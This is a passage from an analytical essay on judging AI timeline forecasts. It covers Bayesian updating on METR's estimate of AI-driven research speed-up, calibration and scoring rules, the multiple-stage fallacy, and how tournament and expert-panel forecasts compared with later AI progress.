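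They took it to mean that AI alone was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast. METR's central figures give about the same number if we take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

The forecasters then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. In each run, the model draws a value for every uncertain input and simulates the future. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs would have AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. In the runs they kept, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months later.

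Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been rising more steeply than that.

Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule, but it treats 1.7 as a fact. Converting METR's range of 1.3 to 3 in the same way gives 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3. A more cautious method would keep every run and weight it by how probable METR's finding would be if that run were true. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting roughly a doubling if AI's real contribution was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The likelihood ratio would then be 6, which would raise the model's 4% to 20%, whereas filtering raises it to 100%.

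A surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong, so taking the 4% at face value would be a mistake too. If the forecasters had allowed a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better one would have given 30%, they would have started at about 9%. METR's finding would then raise that estimate to 38%. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about them.

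Their stated forecasts reflect both the February date and several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But some of those extrapolations used Anthropic's data on its own automation or staff reports of how much AI helped them, so they are not independent checks on what is happening at Anthropic.

### Whether they moved too far

A change in a median date can look larger than the change in probability behind it. The table shows how much METR's finding alone should have raised the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. It assumes that AI's contribution in November 2026 had a 40% chance of being at least 1.7 if the milestone was coming by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance if it was not. The 30% is a guess at what someone with Kokotajlo's August median might have said, and the 15% is a guess for Lifland, who expected later dates.

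| Chance that METR reports a doubling when AI's contribution is smaller | Forecast that started at 30% | Forecast that started at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 30% |
| 2% | 69% | 48% |

On these assumptions, Kokotajlo's move was reasonable even if he trusted METR only moderately. Lifland's is harder to justify, because METR's finding alone does not take him past 50%, even if it was very unlikely to be a mistake. He had other evidence, but much of it came from the same company. The group's agreement on 2027 is also a little suspicious, since people with different priors who see the same evidence should normally still disagree afterwards.

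A forecaster can reasonably move back towards earlier dates after the corrections of 2025 made them later. Those corrections lowered Lifland's chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. If we treat the two milestones as the same and assume that his forecast then fell to 15% and rose to 50%, the squared revisions add up to 0.21. For a forecast that starts at 55%, they should add up to 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so this total shows no sign of excessive movement.

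The right size of the November revision therefore depends mainly on how far to trust METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR has a good reputation for careful measurement, took no payment from Anthropic, and had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But the public evidence alone is consistent with figures as low as 1.1. A forecaster who relies on the redacted evidence should say how much of the revision depends on it.

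### Greenblatt's update in August 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance that it could by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45%.

He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without the jump he had considered possible. Lowering his probability from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53, so he treated the year's results as about half as probable if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. His update for the later date was smaller, with a ratio of 0.82, which makes sense because one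 disappointing year is weaker evidence about the next eight years than about the next four.

Greenblatt also broke his forecast into steps that others could check. He gave about a 25% chance to AI completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would require the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170 days. He thought getting from month-long tasks to full automation would probably take well over a year. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. That criticism would be fair if he had relied on GPT-5 alone, but he used the whole year's trend.

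METR's latest rate, a doubling about every 110 days, is much closer to the pace he thought unlikely than to the one he expected. This does not make his 2025 revision unreasonable, since he could only use the evidence he had seen by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he again expects faster progress and explains what he got wrong. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they were about 20 times as long.

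In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also from 2026, Greenblatt said in advance that his timelines would shorten radically if AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considered this very unlikely at the time. Cotra calculates that METR's finding implies a speed-up at least that large, so if the calculation and the finding are both right, his condition has been met.

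### Two people who resisted the November update

Mowshowitz wrote that he made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's assessment because he had already made major ones. He told people who were making large revisions that this was probably wise but showed they had been mistaken earlier. His complaint, which resembles Carlsmith's, was that they should have expected METR's findings because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research.

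It is a good question, but a large revision does not always reveal an earlier mistake. Someone who correctly gives a result a 4% chance will still see it one time in 25, and should then revise their forecast substantially. The criticism applies to people who expected METR to confirm the companies' statements but waited for the confirmation before revising. Mowshowitz revised early, but his view was not the most extreme. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

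The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in a published explanation, then argued against the revisions that followed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he says that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that it will, but expect progress in other fields to need data that is slow to collect. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

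Tadepalli also doubts how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR found that training compute did not explain much of it, but he says METR did not rule out compute used for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model predicts 1.24 times the usual progress with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute.

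Tadepalli's strongest argument concerns the speed-ups that staff report. The figure of 12 came from informal emoji polls. He calculates that if the true speed-up were even 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computation. Either answer implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

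That comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. But these reasons don't easily explain a difference as large as the one between 1.3 and Cotra's ten. Asking Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's question would help settle it. Answers close to 98% would be strong evidence for the November forecasts, while answers around 40% would be a reason to move them back.

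## Testing a forecast for overconfidence

A forecaster can revise sensibly after every new report and still claim more certainty than the evidence supports. Someone who moves from 97% to 98% on good news, and back to 97% on bad news, may have no grounds for either figure. The most direct check is to see how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibration table shows this by grouping forecasts that stated the same probability. Here is an invented record of 80 forecasts:

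| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 14 |

This forecaster is overconfident, because events they rated unlikely happened more often than they predicted, and events they rated likely happened less often. Bad luck is a possible but poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 90% has only about a 1% chance of being wrong six or more times.

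Two common scores reduce such a record to one number, and lower is better for both. *Automated Oracle*, a blog post on AI forecasting systems, gives the formula for the Brier score, in which p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The log score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

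log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster above | 0.235 | 0.692 |
| The same forecasts, restated as 25%, 35%, 60% and 70% | 0.216 | 0.623 |
| 50% for every question | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The second row replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency. The forecaster put the four groups in the right order, but was so overconfident that their log score was no better than that of someone who answered 50% every time.

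The Brier and log scores differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who is wrong at 90% gets a penalty of 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.3 on the log score. At 99.9%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, so the Brier penalty rises by less than a quarter while the log penalty triples. At 100%, the log penalty is infinite. The log score is therefore the better check on forecasters who state extreme probabilities, although one bad miss can dominate their average.

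A forecaster's good record on other subjects is limited evidence that their AI forecasts are well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling subjects can hide such differences. If someone's 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time for elections and 70% for AI, an equal mixture looks perfectly calibrated.

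### Counting missed ranges

A 90% range should contain the answer nine times out of ten. If a forecaster gives ten independent ranges, the probability that exactly k of them miss is

C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k ranges from ten. Adding the terms from k = 5 to k = 10 gives 0.16%. A calibrated forecaster would therefore miss five or more only about 0.2% of the time, which makes five misses look damning.

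That conclusion is usually too harsh for AI forecasts because the questions are not independent. Benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons all depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI improves much faster than the forecaster expects. If it does, each range misses with probability 60%. Otherwise, each misses with probability 4.4%. Each range still has a 90% chance of being right overall, so the forecaster is calibrated. But the chance of five or more misses is now about 8%, roughly fifty times higher than if the questions were independent.

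In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews five formal forecasts he made in 2025. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He attributes much of his error to one question, whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue. He had often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. Because the two misses largely share this cause, they are closer to one mistake than to two.

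The same reasoning applies to success. Someone who got ten AI forecasts right in one year may have made only one good guess, about the overall pace. Forecasts from several years are better evidence than many forecasts from the same month.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

Scoring forecasts too early can make a calibrated forecaster look bad. Suppose someone in 2025 gave each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and five have happened by the end of 2026. Only those five forecasts have resolved, so a table of resolved forecasts would show that events given a 20% chance happened every time.

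*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured the effect on Metaculus. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still to come. Including those 35 made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline is in the future, even if its answer is already known. Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each year, which lets others score the years that have passed.

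AI forecasts are especially prone to this bias because so many of them are about whether something will happen by a certain date. A benchmark score can pass a forecast early, but nobody can show that it fell short until the deadline. Todd was writing in October 2026, and several of his forecasts were for the end of that year. His two misses are final, as is his success on the share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025. His other two successes, on METR's time horizon and on AI revenue, are provisional. He says his median forecast of $225 billion for the yearly revenue of frontier AI may turn out too high.

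### Carlini's survey

Some tests for overconfidence can be run before any answers are known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked visitors to his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for the probability of an event in half of them and for a 90% range in the other half.

Carlini (2025) published the distribution of answers that February. One question asked respondents to estimate, as a range, what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a major programming contest. Anyone could have been certain of being right by answering "0% to 100%", but the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it was.

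We can run the same test on any set of ranges by counting how many contain each possible answer. The highest count is the largest number of people who can be right. A low maximum on one question isn't enough to show overconfidence, because calibrated 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time on average, and other questions could make up for it. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on all of his questions. For example, at least a few people gave a 90% range of $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the leading AI companies.

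Some respondents also gave an upper limit below 50% on the programming question. Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half of the participants in some contest when he launched the survey, so these respondents were probably wrong when they answered. Forecasters should look up the current value of a quantity that rarely falls before giving a range for it.

The survey shows that the respondents were overconfident as a group, but it can't show which individuals were. Many had probably spent little time on each answer. Carlini planned to start grading in 2026, with any questions that had clear answers by then.

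The test needs only two forecasters. If they answer the same ten questions and their 90% ranges never overlap, at least one of them is wrong on each question, so together they miss at least ten times. Two calibrated forecasters would average two misses.

### Practising on known answers

Forecasters can also practise on questions that already have answers. *Forecasting and prediction*, a LessWrong guide, recommends calibration training, in which people answer factual questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then check whether they were right. This can reveal a general habit of overconfidence within an hour, though it doesn't test what people know about AI.

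A forecaster can test ranges calculated from a fitted trend by counting how many later measurements, left out of the fit, fall inside them. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers), Rob Hyndman reports the result for a widely used family of trend models. Ranges that should have contained 95% of later values contained between 71% and 87%, so they missed about three to six times as often as they should have. A general reason, according to Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), is that models tend to predict new data less accurately than their fit to the old data would suggest.

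This test provides limited evidence about AI forecasts because METR's series covers only a few years, and forecast ranges calculated from overlapping parts of it tend to be right or wrong together.

### The floor under extreme probabilities

An argument can be unsound, and this limits how extreme a forecast based on it should be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula, in which X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound:

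P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument concludes that some disaster has a probability of 0.1%. There is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and if it is, the disaster has a probability of 10%. The forecast should then be

0.1% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 = 0.595%

or about 0.6%, six times what the argument says. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even an argument that the disaster is impossible would only support a forecast of 0.5%, which is the floor.

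Error rates in published papers can help us judge whether a 5% chance of an unsound argument is too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this as a lower limit, because many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

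Even careful physicists make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out what one form of lithium would contribute. An American particle accelerator ran for five years with a gap in its safety argument, which relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Anyone alive to make that argument would observe the Earth's survival even if the danger were real. A corrected analysis still found the risk tiny. Forecasters of AGI have much less theory to work with than these physicists had, so 5% seems modest.

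The probability of the event if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate. It is the probability the forecaster would give without the argument, so it usually has to come from a reference class or some other prior. Someone who would have said 0.1% without the argument can keep saying 0.1%, but then the argument has not changed the forecast.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a moderate forecast, but it will usually raise a forecast of 0.1%, because almost any other estimate is higher. For the same reason, it will usually lower a forecast of 99.9%. If an argument gives a probability of 40%, a 5% chance that the argument is wrong makes little difference. With 10% as the alternative estimate, the forecast falls only to 38.5%.

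One forecaster in the opening example gave AI a 1% chance of completing year-long software projects by the end of 2028, because they thought language models cannot plan. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is wrong, and a 50% chance of success if it is wrong, the forecast should be about 6%. Someone who says 99% because they find Vinge's argument convincing should lower their forecast to about 94% if they have the same doubts.

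A second argument can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%, and the disaster forecast falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider similarly used three arguments, with each later one covering the possible failure of those before it. Arguments about AI often share a premise, which makes a second argument much less helpful.

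### Multiplying many steps

Multiplying many moderate probabilities can also produce an extreme forecast. If an outcome requires seven steps and each has a 60% chance, the product is 0.6⁷, or 2.8%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 21%. Few people could confidently say whether 60% or 80% is the better estimate for a step, yet the choice changes the forecast more than sevenfold.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction market prices implied 74%.

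Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

1. Forecasters multiply the probabilities that each step has on its own. They should use the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded.
2. They treat a step as necessary when there is another way around it.
3. They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so every extra step lowers the product, and a sceptic can always think of more steps.

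A simple example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad for all seven steps. In good conditions each step has a 90% chance, and in bad conditions 30%, so each one on its own has a 60% chance. Multiplying gives 2.8%, as before. But the true probability is

0.5 × 0.9⁷ + 0.5 × 0.3⁷ = 24%

because anyone who sees the first few steps succeed can infer that conditions are good.

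The third mistake is easy for careful people to make. Forecasters who are too cautious about every step can end up much too sure about the whole. To agree with the markets, Silver would have had to give Trump something like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and both figures sound overconfident.

Yudkowsky recommends never using the method, but Kaufman (2016) defends it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman points out that he had used conditional probabilities, although he accepts that it is hard to imagine fully how surprising it would be if the early steps all succeeded. He argues that splitting a claim into steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go too smoothly. Businesses routinely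 use the method to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and he says they do much better than by guessing the total.

Splitting a forecast into separate probabilities also lets readers find errors they couldn't find in a single overall figure. In the first version of Kaufman's own estimate, the categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. A reader noticed, and Kaufman corrected it.

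Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities is not a mistake. To check a particular case, a forecaster can merge the seven steps into three and estimate again. If the answer rises from 3% to 20%, the first estimate was low largely because of the number of steps. The forecaster can also ask whether success at the early steps should raise the probabilities of the later ones, and by how much.

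Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing alternatives instead of steps. Ten routes to AGI by 2030, each with a 10% chance, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if they are independent. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the combined chance could be close to 10%.

### Signs in trend forecasts and in priors

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a trend forecast: random variation, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. Forecasters usually count only the first. The other three correspond to warning signs:

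- The forecast uses a single curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that defensible models could give materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate. A forecaster should show at least two curves that fit the data about equally well.
- It treats estimated parameters as exact, as the *AI 2027* model did with the rate at which doublings shorten.
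- It leaves out the possibility of a break. By the Lindy rule, the AI trend that began in 2019 has a 22% chance of breaking within two years. If a forecast says 97% as long as the trend lasts, and a break would leave the chance at 50%, the overall figure is about 87%.

Forecasts that rest on a prior have two signs of their own:

- An extreme number comes from one argument. Ask how likely the argument is to be wrong, and what the forecaster would believe without it.
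- New data make no difference. A forecast that would be the same after a very fast METR result and a very slow one can be reasonable for a claim about the year 2100, but it is hard to defend for one about 2028.

### Underconfidence and wide ranges

Underconfidence is the opposite fault. If events that a forecaster puts at 70% happen 85% of the time, the forecaster knows more than the probabilities reflect. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* cites Baron and colleagues, who found that pushing underconfident forecasts towards 0 or 1 can improve them. One way to do this is to multiply the log odds by a number greater than 1. Doubling the log odds turns 70% into 84%.

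Platt scaling, a more general method, uses past results to estimate that multiplier and a constant that corrects a bias towards yes or no. A multiplier below 1 corrects overconfidence by making forecasts less extreme. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of AI forecasting systems by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The method needs a record of resolved forecasts to show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, because making an overconfident person's forecasts more extreme makes them worse.

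People who know about overconfidence may be tempted to give very wide ranges. If we only count misses, the widest range always wins, so a fair test also has to penalise width. The Winkler score, which *Evaluating a prediction interval* uses alongside coverage, does this. For a 90% range it is

width + 20 × distance by which the answer falls outside the range

and lower is better. Suppose three people forecast a time horizon that turns out to be 100 hours, and we measure width and distance in doublings.

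| 90% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 hours | 1 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 to 160 hours | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 4,096 hours | 12 | 0 | 12.0 |

The third forecaster was right but did worse than the first, who was wrong, because a range from an hour to about two working years rules out very little.

Sometimes a very wide range is justified. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised by either of two very different futures. Language models might do most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or they might only improve and get cheaper in ordinary ways over five years. He thought other people should have equally wide error bars, which was reasonable given the evidence in early 2025.

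But a forecaster who has good reasons for a wide range should give a narrower one for next spring than for 2030, and should narrow the 2030 range as results come in. Someone who gave the two futures equal weight in March 2025 and still does has to believe that the results of the past 21 months were equally likely in both.

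## How both kinds of forecast have done

One forecaster's record is mostly evidence about that forecaster. We need many people's answers to the same questions to find out whether people have generally expected too much or too little of AI, and whether a simple trend line would have been more accurate than their judgement. Several large groups have given such answers since 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

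The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates and slow growth inputs discussed earlier, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The incentives rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

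By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The log scores below are calculated from those probabilities.

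| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Lower log scores are better, and a 50% forecast of Olympiad gold would have scored 0.69. Both groups did badly on that question, but the experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. If a reader started with even odds on which group understood AI better, this one result would move those odds to 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts.

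All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. Treating them as independent would raise the odds in favour of the experts to 65 to 1. Suppose a superforecaster thought very fast progress had a 10% chance, and that all four results were nearly certain if it happened and nearly impossible if it didn't. They would have given each result about 10% and been perfectly calibrated. In that case the four results amount to one surprise that had a 10% chance of happening, and the odds in favour of the experts are closer to 3 to 1.

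The forecasts of spending and algorithms suggest a shared cause of this kind. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts by 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' highest rate for algorithmic progress was a factor of about 1.6 a year and the experts' was 1.7, while later estimates of the actual rate are near 3. People who expect slow growth in spending and slow algorithmic progress will also expect low benchmark scores.

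The experts' higher expectations made them less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount captured that year and the superforecasters' was 32 times. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect more from new technology than generalists do, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

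### People against two simple rules

The Institute also compared the participants with two rules that need no judgement, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

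The comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well trend extrapolation did against human judgement on the AI questions alone. Many of the 38 asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on questions like that. A rule that predicts no change can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose even higher than people had forecast. These benchmarks were new in 2022, so trend extrapolation would have had only a handful of scores to work from.

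The tournament therefore gives forecasters a good reason to start from the trend on most questions. It helps much less in deciding whether to trust a steep new trend, which is the choice that matters most for AI.

### The LEAP panel

The Institute's next project put the same choice to a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. In his October 2026 review, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with what happened.

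| Question | What the panel expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

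The 32% and the 23% were Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they came within three points of that more than three years early. The programming forecasts were off by just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

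When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's slow rate for 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

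So on this question the panel followed the wrong trend, or at least gave the answer that trend would have given. Their longer forecast is harder to explain that way. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in late February 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. Together, the experts' two medians imply that the horizon would double every seven months until December 2026 and then roughly every two and a half to three years. The medians may come from different people, but somebody on the panel must have expected progress to slow sharply, and no measurement suggested that it would.

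AI may already have reached the eight-hour mark. On the illustrative curve used earlier, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

The panellists have changed their forecasts slightly in response to events. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. The average rose by 0.2 among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. In the spring survey the median expert still put AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The definition of AGI is demanding, since a majority of the panel would have to agree that one affordable system outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk job.

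Superforecasters also expected AI to become good at forecasting sooner than experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median date from 2024 for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Institute's finding and says that AI has not matched superforecasters in work for Good Judgment's own clients, though it admits that the sample is small. The 2028 forecast now looks cautious, but it remains open because it requires AI to beat the superforecaster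 baseline, not just match it.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their worst mistakes about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

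The researchers could have had a median of 2054 and still thought 2026 possible. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance over 29 years works out to 2.4% a year, or just under 5% over the first two years. A forecaster who gave the result 5% would have a log score of about 3, between the two groups' scores for the Olympiad. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

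The same question in the 2023 survey had produced a shorter wait of 27 years, which points to 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Those choices, or who happened to reply, could explain a difference of four years but not a miss of 28, so the longer wait doesn't show that researchers grew more doubtful in 2024.

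The LEAP experts did better in 2025. Their typical estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. But Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Spread evenly over 15 years, those figures imply yearly chances of 10.5% and 2.4%. A solution within about a year should have surprised even the optimists, though it still favours their forecast over the pessimists' by more than four to one.

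The pace of AI progress partly explains this miss, as it does the others. Todd adds a second reason, closer to a philosophical prior. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having an original idea. Many people who doubted that AI would do research mathematics believed something similar. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

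Some sceptics had said in advance what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists dismissed the idea of an AI takeover in their lifetimes. They said there would be warning signs first, such as AI solving Millennium problems, and that this would be the time to panic. He has since changed his view, and he criticises people who respond to each achievement by naming a new one that would convince them. His criticism is fair when someone did name the earlier test, but it applies less to people who never thought mathematics was a good guide to the dangers of AI.

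We should also expect forecasts to be too low by the largest margin in mathematics, since computers can often check proofs. A forecaster who was off by decades on the Riemann hypothesis may be much closer on tasks that are harder to check. The proofs also don't show that large practical effects will follow soon. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the hundreds of results OpenAI published in October, although he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

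### Forecasts that came closer

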